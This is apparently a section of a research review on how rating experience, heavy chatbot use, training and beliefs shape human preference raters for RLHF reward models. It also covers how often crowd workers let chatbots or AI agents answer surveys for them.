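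Some causes of conditioning in surveys should matter less in rating. Choosing between two answers about a shirt doesn't require a rater to remember last year's income or admit to taking drugs, and she can't avoid follow-up questions by picking one answer over the other. But raters' tastes may be easier to change than many of the attitudes that surveys measure. Pew found no sign that panel membership changed which party people identified with, but many people have held that identity for years. Few people have firm views on whether a chatbot should use headings, so a rater may form her first real opinion about it on the job.

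Survey participants may answer more frankly with experience, as they learn that they lose nothing by admitting, for example, that they rarely follow the news. Feedback could reverse this finding for raters by making them less candid. If a rater prefers a two-sentence answer to a long one and the developer marks her down for it on two "golden" test examples, she has a good reason to pick the long one the third time, especially if she could lose her job for disagreeing too often.

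Developers publish little about how they grade raters or when they drop them, so outsiders can't judge how common this pressure is. Grading should at least discourage careless work, since a rater who clicks at random will often disagree with the developer's verdicts. It would probably do less to deter a rater who has learned to save time by always picking the longer answer. If the developer's own researchers usually prefer longer answers, that rater will pass most of the checks and appear to have good judgement.

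## How rating work changes the people who rate

Surveys give only indirect evidence of how months of rating change a person. In a few studies, researchers have observed raters more directly, by giving them the same material twice, following them through a long project, or training them and comparing their choices with other people's. Most of these studies were small, and in most the raters labelled tweets or dialogues rather than choosing between chatbot answers.

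### Rating as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that AI developers should borrow the methods of survey research. A rating screen looks much like a web survey, with a question and a set of answers to pick from. To answer well, a person has to understand the question, search her memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the options, and can take a shortcut at any step. Unlike survey respondents, who finish when the questions run out, raters often judge one similar item after another until they decide to stop.

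According to survey theory, this repetition could make raters either more conscientious or more careless. Eckman and colleagues also expect contrast effects, in which a very hateful post makes the next one seem milder. One rater who rescored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar tendency to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. A fairly long chatbot answer might likewise look concise after several very long ones.

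Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive if it appeared late in the sequence. The experiment's design made it impossible to determine why, but the raters may have got tired, grown used to the language, or learned to apply a different standard.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, the experiment with 917 crowdworkers, raters flagged fewer tweets for a problem when they looked for it second. Two of the five groups went through up to 50 tweets looking for either offensive language or hate speech, then went through the same tweets again looking for the other. Raters who looked for offensive language first found it in 59.0% of tweets, compared with 54.4% for those who looked for it second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. The researchers suggest that fatigue may have made the second-pass labels worse, because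 their models had more trouble predicting the offensive-language labels from that pass, though not the hate-speech labels. The language may also have lost some of its shock, since the raters had already read every tweet once.

The layout of the task also affected the models. Raters who answered both questions on one screen flagged the fewest tweets. When predicting offensive language, the model trained on their labels differed more from the other four models than those four differed from one another.

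Developers can shuffle the items so that raters see them in different orders. This spreads contrast effects across the items, but it can't correct for a change that all raters go through. If everyone has become harder to shock by the time they reach their fortieth tweet, shuffling only changes which tweet each person rates fortieth.

### What practice teaches

The most detailed study of how raters learn is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026). Twenty-five people looked for signs of social influence in AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to sway a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. For each dialogue, they chose from 20 techniques, such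 as flattery, and described the likely consequences in their own words.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, others | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Agreement among experts (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among others | 0.290 | 0.286 |

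The raters applied almost the same number of technique labels both times (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of their original labels for a given technique. Some changes look like learning. Raters used the broad label "liking" 25% less often and the more specific "labeling" 46% more often. They kept about three quarters of their labels for techniques with obvious signs, such as flattery.

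It is less clear whether the new labels were better. Agreement did not improve significantly across the whole group, and raters can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Their self-assessments were also mixed. They thought they had become more competent at spotting influence, but they rated their performance on the task lower than before.

The researchers had no answer key, so they used language models to test the quality of the labels. They gave one model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how closely its labels for other dialogues overlapped with the raters' labels. The overlap was 0.521 with examples from the first round and 0.536 with examples from the last. A second model, fine-tuned on the labels, also did slightly better with the later ones.

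However, the same 25 people supplied the labels for the test after the first round. The later examples may have worked better because the raters had settled into habits by then, good or bad. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers accepted any technique that two of the five raters had chosen, instead of the three required in the main test. Practice may not explain all of the advantage either, since the raters attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, and no comparison group attended it without doing the labelling.

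The study is good evidence that a month of labelling changes how people apply a set of definitions, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate. The gains were mostly among people who already knew the subject, so a psychologist who rates for a month may improve more than a parent who does the same work. A study that compares only "experienced" and "inexperienced" raters would not show this difference.

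Skill can also change within a single sitting, which is easier to see when the questions have right answers. In the public dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 images of things such as animals and vehicles. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) reports that some workers' accuracy changed considerably as they worked. One improved over the first few images, was nearly perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers picked this worker for the distinctive pattern, so the example doesn't show how common such drift is.

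### Fatigue in a long project

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the tone of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students labelled a training batch and then seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of the seven to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

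Over the same period, the students' runs of identical labels grew longer. The average run rose from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. The researchers think these two had begun to label with little thought.

But attentive raters also produce runs of the same label. If tweets arrive in random order, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance that two consecutive tweets have different labels. The finished dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, so two randomly chosen tweets have different labels about 62% of the time, and runs would average 1.6 tweets. A rater who carefully judged 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85. The longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets or in where the students drew the line between neutral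 and negative, which was by far their most common disagreement.

Rushing doesn't explain the falling agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but mostly early on, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, and the students spread their work over more days. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider academic pressure a plausible reason for this.

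An agreement of 0.98 is very high for judgements of tone. The researchers say the students worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but three people who reach the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting in the same room. If they sometimes discussed the tweets, the lower agreement in later batches could be closer to what three independent readers would produce.

With three raters and so many possible causes, the study can't establish that long projects wear people out. It also can't show whether a tired rater would choose between chatbot answers at random or tend to pick the longer one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking preference data for distortions that arise when a rater's state changes during the work, but presents them only as a possibility.

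### How often raters contradict themselves

A rater who reverses an earlier choice hasn't necessarily changed her taste, because people often reverse choices within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some choices may have changed to a tie, which the researchers also counted as disagreement.

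Ghafouri and colleagues found contradictions over even shorter periods. One PRISM participant saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with the same greeting three times and scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100. Most participants finished the PRISM study in little more than an hour, so long experience is an unlikely explanation. In PluriHarms, where people scored the harmfulness of prompts, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

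PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. When one person scored both prompts in a pair, the two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. PluriHarms measured consistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of her prompts. It did not use repeated or reworded prompts. Under this measure, a rater who gives 90 to a request for dangerous instructions and 10 to a question about prevention would look inconsistent, and she would have a lower average than someone who gives both prompts 90. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore separate people who draw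 distinctions from people who react to the subject, so the gap alone doesn't show that steadier raters are stricter or that a developer who keeps only them will get a more cautious chatbot.

Removing the inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. There, Ghafouri and colleagues describe drawing five raters at a time, as a developer with a small budget might. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

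The researchers also tested whether a rater's traits could predict inconsistency. For PluriHarms, the traits were ethnicity, sex, LGBTQ identity, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxicity and three psychological measures. None had more than a small effect, so a developer can't use them to screen out inconsistent raters. The researchers reported a similar result for PRISM. But they didn't test previous rating work in PluriHarms, and PRISM doesn't record it. The results therefore don't rule out a large difference in consistency, in either direction, between experienced and new raters.

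Knowing the subject seems to help raters stay consistent. In the study of social influence, the experts' last-round labels matched their own first-round labels more closely than the other raters' did (0.51 against 0.39 on the agreement scale). Even the experts changed many of their labels, though a rater who is learning should change some.

### Teaching raters what to prefer

Developers train raters deliberately, and experiments show that even brief training can change people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination. The score falls by one point for each move and rises by one for each coin and by 50 on arrival. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short routes.

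The researchers tried to move people towards one of two rules for judging routes: choose the one that collects more points along the way, or choose the one that shows better decisions, even if the points come later. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination might win under the first rule and lose under the second.

Ten people learned each rule, practised it with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of routes. Ten others compared the same pairs without learning either rule. Each rule predicted the choices of the people who had learned it significantly better than those of the untrained group (p < 0.01).

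Changing only the question had a relatively small effect. In groups of nine, people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved significantly towards the first rule, compared with people asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved people slightly towards the second rule, but the shift wasn't statistically significant. In a version of the game that involved chance, one wording shifted choices significantly towards a rule it wasn't meant to encourage.

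In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers showed each route's score under one of the rules without telling anyone to follow that rule. This also moved people's choices towards the rule. Similarly, showing raters the word count of each chatbot answer might lead them to give more weight to length.

The training carried over only partly to a new game. Some people learned a rule in the vehicle game and then compared routes in a spaceship game. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions chose no differently from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that judging decisions was tiring, especially for people who also had to learn a new game.

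Obedient raters also did not always produce better training data. An algorithm learned to play well more often from the choices of people who had learned the second rule than from those of the untrained group. When people had learned the first rule, the algorithm did worse than it would have if they had not been trained, at least in the original game.

The training changed how participants turned a known goal into a choice. It did not need to change what they valued, because they all knew how many points everything was worth. A developer's guidelines may work the same way. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that instruction affects choices in a simple game, but they don't show that it changes taste, or how much similar training would change choices between chatbot answers.

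A lighter intervention can also shift judgements. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 raters did an exercise about lived experience as part of the task, while 44 others did not. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. The exercise raised ratings by 0.28 among people the researchers had classed as having lived experience and by 0.40 among everyone else. If it had worked mainly by bringing back relevant memories, it should have had a larger effect on the people with lived experience. Raters may instead have inferred from the exercise what kind of answer the researchers were hoping for.

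Raters can also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have. An experienced rater has had more time to think about how their answers will be used than someone who clicks a feedback button, although those experiments were not about experience.

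### Does taste change?

*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) compared how people with and without rating experience judge real AI answers. In the study, 57 IBM employees chose between answers that contained harmful or biased content and versions that a second model had rewritten to remove it. They preferred the rewritten version about two thirds of the time.

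The abstract lists familiarity with rating work among the things that significantly influenced people's evaluations, but the results barely support this. People without rating experience were 30% less likely to choose the rewritten version overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience made a difference only to judgements of relevance, where the evidence was borderline (p-values of 0.054 and 0.04). The researchers tested four background traits against each of four criteria, and 16 tests would produce about one significant result by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

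Only six of the 57 people had any rating experience, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. In the published counts, 420 of the study's 684 choices came from these six people, but they could have made only 72 if everyone made 12 choices. If the same error affected the analysis, some of the raters it treated as experienced were beginners.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a very small study, tracked two raters' taste over time. The raters judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers, such as those built on "rather than", were annoying. Eighty of the items came up a second time without warning. One rater gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

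The changes in these repeats went equally in both directions and left the overall rate where it was, so there was little sign of drift. But the second rater became harsher between batches, finding 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. The rate was level within each batch, so a change of mood or standards between the two days seems more likely than a gradual effect of practice.

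None of these studies shows that rating work changes what people like in a chatbot's answers, and none was large enough to rule it out. Hidden repeats could settle the question if a developer used them on a larger scale. Suppose a rater changes her mind on 30% of repeated pairs, about as often as the ten people did after three days. If a year of practice raised her rate of choosing formatted answers by six percentage points, she would switch to the formatted answer on 18% of the pairs and away from it on 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that imbalance, a developer would need to show her about 650 pairs twice, which is roughly a tenth as many pairs as each of Anthropic's busiest workers judged.

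## Whether heavy chatbot users prefer different answers

Heavy chatbot use could change which answers people prefer, even if they have never rated answers for pay. People with AI experience already make up a much larger share of paid panels than of the public, so any such change could affect what a reward model learns. PRISM is well suited to testing for a difference, because participants reported how often they used language models before they scored any answers. Analyses of the data have found no clear difference between heavy and light users, but they have mostly tested something other than which answers the two groups prefer.

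### Usage and ratings in PRISM

Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants with different amounts of chatbot experience to see how well their ratings matched what they said they wanted. Each participant had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, before talking to any model. The researchers built a rough measure of each quality from the text of the answers. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words such as names. If someone who cared a lot about factuality also gave higher scores to answers with more of these, her stated priorities matched her ratings.

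This match did not differ significantly between people who were very familiar with language models and people who were unfamiliar with them, or between weekly and less frequent users. The smallest p-value was 0.25.

These comparisons were unlikely to reveal a difference because the match was close to zero for the whole sample. When a participant rated a quality one standard deviation more important, a one-standard-deviation increase in the text measure of that quality raised their score for an answer by only 0.09 more points out of 100. The match was much stronger, at 0.93 points, when the researchers measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, but they compared experience groups using only the text measures. The estimates were also imprecise. The gap between very familiar and unfamiliar people was −0.26 points, and its p-value implies a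 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.2, which includes gaps several times larger than the average match.

Even a precise result would not show whether heavy and light users have the same taste, because both groups could reward exactly what they say they want while wanting different things. Chen and colleagues do not report whether heavy users reward length, formatting or refusals differently from light users, which is the comparison that matters for a reward model.

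In their closest test, the researchers fitted a statistical model to other participants' ratings, and it correctly predicted the order of pairs of answers 65.8% of the time. They then let the importance of each feature vary with a participant's demographics and AI experience. This change could have improved the predictions if, for example, heavy users cared much less about length. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85).

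That result counts against a very large difference, but the model added experience and demographics together, so errors in estimating the many extra weights could have hidden any useful information about chatbot use. A real difference in taste may also barely improve accuracy, because it changes the predicted winner only when two answers were nearly tied. For example, participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations clearly gave length less weight, but adding this information improved accuracy by only 0.13 points.

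Participants differed enough that heavy users could have distinct preferences. In the units Chen and colleagues used, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If people's weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. The published analysis does not show whether heavy users are more common in that 9%.

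PRISM's public data would allow a direct test. About 28% of participants used a language model at least weekly. If they rewarded length about a third less than the other participants did, comparing the two groups would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate is based on the precision of the average effect of length.

Such a test would have to control for what people asked. Participants favored longer answers more strongly when their prompts were longer, and more strongly in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones. A heavy user who writes detailed prompts may therefore pick longer answers because her questions need them. This confusion is less of a problem for a reward model, which receives the prompt along with the answers and can learn to favor longer answers only for detailed prompts.

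PRISM also can't show how people feel about very long answers, because the researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57. A daily user might prefer 60 words to 40 and still be tired of 300-word answers with headings.

### The same people two years later

In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's original participants came back for a second study. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, report that many had become heavy users in the 22 months since the first one:

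| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves very familiar with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

Overall, 76% used language models more often than before, and only 4% used them less.

Participants' stated preferences hardly changed. When shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half chose to edit their descriptions, changing about 120 characters on average. The researchers also sorted people's wishes into 20 topics, and only one, guidance tailored to the user, became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

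But these descriptions were mostly about general qualities such as honesty and politeness. Someone can still want an honest, polite chatbot while growing tired of bulleted lists. People may also tend to agree with what they wrote earlier, and leaving the text unchanged took less effort than rewriting it.

People can be poor judges of their own preferences, too. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them answer. Across 750 choices, participants mainly wanted help with replies that would take a lot of effort to write, and urgency made almost no difference. Yet when asked what had mattered, they ranked urgency first on average.

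Frequent AI users were not significantly better or worse at describing their preferences, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' result. People who felt uncomfortable with AI were worse at describing theirs, but they all ranked urgency first, which suggests there were very few of them. The participants chose which task to hand over, and that choice doesn't show which of two finished drafts they would prefer.

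The ratings from 2025 are better evidence about taste than the descriptions. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings from 2023, and the third was also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with a written profile of the participant in its instructions. Participants sent all four the same opening prompt and picked the best reply, so each model would have been picked 25% of the time by chance.

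| | Chosen as best first reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on 2023 ratings and adapted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a written profile | 17.7% |

Few of these people used chatbots daily when they gave their ratings, but two years later they preferred replies from a model trained on those ratings. If heavy use had reversed the group's tastes, the training should have made the model less popular. Some individual tastes also seem to have lasted. After full conversations, participants scored the adapted model 1.5 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on everyone's ratings, a small but statistically significant gain.

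The group still preferred longer replies. Each additional 100 characters made the odds that a participant would choose a reply 1.57 times as high, a gap of 0.45 points in the Bradley-Terry model. The two models trained on PRISM ratings wrote first replies of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model. The extra length explains a good part of their advantage, though the adapted model kept a significant lead after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

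These main results pool heavy and light users, so they could obscure a large difference between the two groups. Suppose the 32% who used chatbots daily had become indifferent to length, while everyone else rewarded it by 0.67 points per 100 characters. The average would still be about 0.45. A reward model fitted only to the daily users would give longer replies no bonus, while one fitted to the others would give a bonus about 50% larger than that of a model fitted to everyone.

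The PRISM-X data link each person's responses from both years, so researchers could compare people whose chatbot use grew with the 20% or so whose use stayed the same. Any change in preferences would be hard to detect because the ratings are noisy. Even within a single round, participants ranked their highest-scored model first only 68.8% of the time. People also chose how much to use chatbots, so the comparison would not be a true experiment, and those who liked the chatbots' answers best may have increased their use the most.

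### Recognising a chatbot's style

Heavy users might come to dislike typical chatbot answers because they have seen so many of them. There is good evidence that some frequent users recognise the style easily. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read 60 articles, half written by GPT-4o. The freelancers received no training or feedback.

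| | Five frequent users of chatbots for writing | Four other freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 3–4% | about 52% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The other four did little better than guessing, although they were almost as confident. They tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone. The frequent users knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. Across five experiments, the frequent users' majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

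The result comes from only five people, who were chosen for more than how often they used chatbots. Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers, one of whom edited AI-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then looked for four more people with backgrounds similar to that freelancer's. The final group therefore shared experience of writing and editing with AI, and perhaps a professional interest in prose.

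The kind of use also seems to matter. Some of the four weaker detectors used chatbots, but not for writing. A programmer who asks for code fifty times a day is a heavy user, but the study gives no reason to expect her to notice an overused word in an essay.

Even a skilled detector can struggle with a new model. When the articles came from o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model, four of the five frequent users still identified at least 90% of them, but the fifth identified only 16.7%. That person missed every article when the researchers had o1-Pro write in a more human style. Another user did noticeably worse with articles by Anthropic's Claude, which that user had never tried, though three others who were new to Claude did very well.

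People can also recognise a chatbot's style without disliking it. An editor may spot chatbot writing in seconds and still be happy to have a chatbot summarise a meeting.

### Does recognition lead to dislike?

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested both whether raters could tell human from AI text and which they preferred. The 19 raters were students and researchers who worked with language models and judged text in their native languages. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, they told the two apart 87.6% of the time on average.

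Ten raters then chose their favorite version of various texts. They could pick the human version, an ordinary AI version, an AI version written with instructions to sound more human, or none of them. The human version won about half the time, but the results varied with how well people had recognised the AI text:

| | Recognition of AI text | Usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese questions and essays | Nearly perfect | Human, with exceptions |
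| Russian news, one rater | Perfect | Human |
| Russian news, two other raters | Medium | AI |
| Russian summaries, Arabic summaries and tweets | Medium or poor | AI, in at least two thirds of cases |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people favor human writing when they recognise it, and otherwise tend to like the AI version. Differences in quality could produce the same pattern. A model might write summaries as well as a person does but write hollow essays. The essays would be easier to recognise and duller to read than the summaries, so people would tend to dislike the text they recognised as AI even if recognising it didn't affect their preference.

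The Russian news comparison partly avoids this problem because all three raters judged articles from the same dataset. But with so few raters, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The rater who recognised every AI article may have had different tastes for other reasons.

Recognising AI text didn't always make people prefer the human version, either. Raters were almost perfect at identifying AI answers to questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Yet on a set of Zhihu questions about emotional problems, three of the four raters preferred the AI answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited.

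Together with Russell and colleagues' results, these findings suggest, but do not show, that heavy users dislike the typical chatbot style. Frequent users recognise AI writing, and people who recognise it often prefer human writing. If heavy users do too, they would choose the two-sentence answer about the wine stain over the one with headings and bullet points.

This doesn't quite follow, because someone who rates chatbot answers usually knows that both came from a machine. If the raters in Wang and colleagues' study were simply loyal to human authors, they would have no reason to choose one AI answer over another. For the conclusion to hold, they must dislike the style itself. There are signs that they do, as Wang and colleagues describe the AI-written Chinese essays as wordy, superficial and more like lectures than conversation. But the study had no ordinary users, who might have found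 the essays just as dull without being able to explain why.

A better test would use pairs of AI answers with the same content, only one of which contains the stock phrases and formulaic endings that the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study recognised. If heavy users chose the plainer answer more often than light users did, the difference could not come from loyalty to human writers.

Selection could have the opposite effect. People who dislike how chatbots write may use them rarely or give them up, so the remaining heavy users would be unusually tolerant of the style. *Beyond Average Gains* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a weak hint of this. The study randomly assigned computing students to learn about algorithms with either an ordinary text chatbot or a more structured tool with animations, and analysed 282 questionnaires. Among students with the ordinary chatbot, those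 who rarely used chatbots gave it lower ratings for adoption and for managing their learning.

The infrequent users may never have liked chatbots, or may not have known what to ask. Li and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as exploratory. The students also rated the tool as a whole, so their ratings can't show which of two answers they would have preferred.

Daily use might gradually make people dislike formulaic answers, while those who dislike them most might stop using chatbots every day. If both happen, heavy and light users could have similar preferences on average, even though daily use changes what people like. To see the change, researchers would have to follow people from when they start using chatbots and keep asking about their preferences, including those who quit.

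### Beliefs about what a system can do

Heavy users could also choose different answers because they have different beliefs about what a chatbot can be trusted to do, even if their tastes are the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility with self-driving cars in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. A car might take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives well may prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes may prefer the long one, even though both want it to arrive quickly and safely.

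Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry form but make the scores depend on what the rater expects the system to do next. In a simple version of their example, the safe option is worth 0 points. The risky one leads to a fork, where the system either gains 10 points or loses 10. If a rater thinks it will take the losing branch with probability q, she values the risky option at

10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q

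A rater who thinks the risky option has a 20% chance of losing values it at 6 points and chooses it. A rater who thinks the chance is 60% values it at −2 points and chooses the safe option. A standard reward model fitted to their choices would treat them as wanting different things.

To test whether beliefs affect choices, the researchers recruited people through Prolific and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a car drive well, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips to help improve a self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other drove more cautiously.

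People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The difference was fairly small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

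The final analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because others failed attention checks. It also counted only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the result may not apply to choices people were less sure about. The result is still decent evidence that a short video can change people's choices, and years of using a chatbot could plausibly do the same.

How a heavy user's choices would change is harder to predict. Suppose two answers to a question about medicine give the same correct dose, but the second also suggests checking the leaflet. A daily user who has caught the chatbot inventing figures may prefer the second answer, while one who has had a year of correct answers may find the reminder tiresome. Dandekar and colleagues didn't compare frequent and infrequent users. Their theory concerns systems whose later actions can go wrong, so it applies more naturally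 to an AI agent booking a trip than to a single written answer.

If heavy users' beliefs are more accurate, their choices may also be more useful for training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff and sometimes moved at random. They trained it on the choices of simulated raters who held different beliefs about how often it moved at random. Raters with accurate beliefs produced the best agent at three of the four rates tested. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never moved at random produced a better one.

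## Raters who let a chatbot do the rating

A paid rater can paste a prompt and two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and choose the one it recommends. The developer receives a choice that looks like any other, and the reward model learns the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's. Some developers collect AI judgements on purpose, but then they know which data came from a model.

There is no good public estimate of how often raters let a chatbot do the rating. Researchers have mostly studied paid participants who have a chatbot write their answers to open-ended questions, which is easier to detect.

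### How common it is

Early measurements of chatbot use by crowd workers came from summarising medical abstracts, a task that suits chatbots very well. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the task to workers on MTurk. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave it to 168 workers on Prolific. Both teams used a classifier to tell chatbot summaries from human ones.

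In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used an ordinary survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, people who pasted at least once per open-ended question, and people who admitted using a chatbot. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three Prolific studies with 928 participants, in which researchers looked for pasted text and for answers longer than the recorded typing could have produced.

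Two other teams asked Prolific users directly about their chatbot use. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that Janet Xu of Stanford and two colleagues surveyed about 800 users. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 German residents for *Hybrid Panels*, a pilot led by the German research institute GESIS.

| Participants | Evidence of chatbot use | Share |
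|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 2023, summaries | Classifier and keystrokes | 33–46% |
| Prolific, July 2023, summaries | Classifier | 33–35% |
| Prolific, Stanford survey | Admitted using one for open-ended answers | About a third |
| Prolific, May–July 2025 | Pasting or missing keystrokes | About 9% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025, drone survey | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% |
| MTurk, July–August 2025, drone survey | Copying and pasting, or admission | 83.7% |
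| Prolific in Germany, June 2026 | Admitted using one to write answers or pick options | 6% |

The Prolific figures after 2024 are lower, but they come from different tasks and methods, so they don't prove that chatbot use has fallen. The Stanford survey also asked about people's survey work in general rather than one task.

Xu and Malkin's samples were small. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 3% to 19% and 71% to 91%. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but the MTurk figure probably reflects other problems too. About two fifths of those workers had closely related internet addresses, which suggests coordinated accounts, and some may have said they used a chatbot only because they were clicking at random.

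Copying and pasting alone is a poor measure of chatbot use. In a Prolific pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*). But in the 2023 Prolific study, the classifier identified only 55% of the summaries by people who had copied text as chatbot-written.

An AI agent can also complete a survey by itself, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* estimates, from 5,200 respondents, that agents made up 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on nine other platforms. Prolific funded the work and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sean Westwood, who objects that outsiders can't verify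 the result because Prolific has not shared the tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests meant to detect AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been careless humans, so the true rate is uncertain.

### Are veterans to blame?

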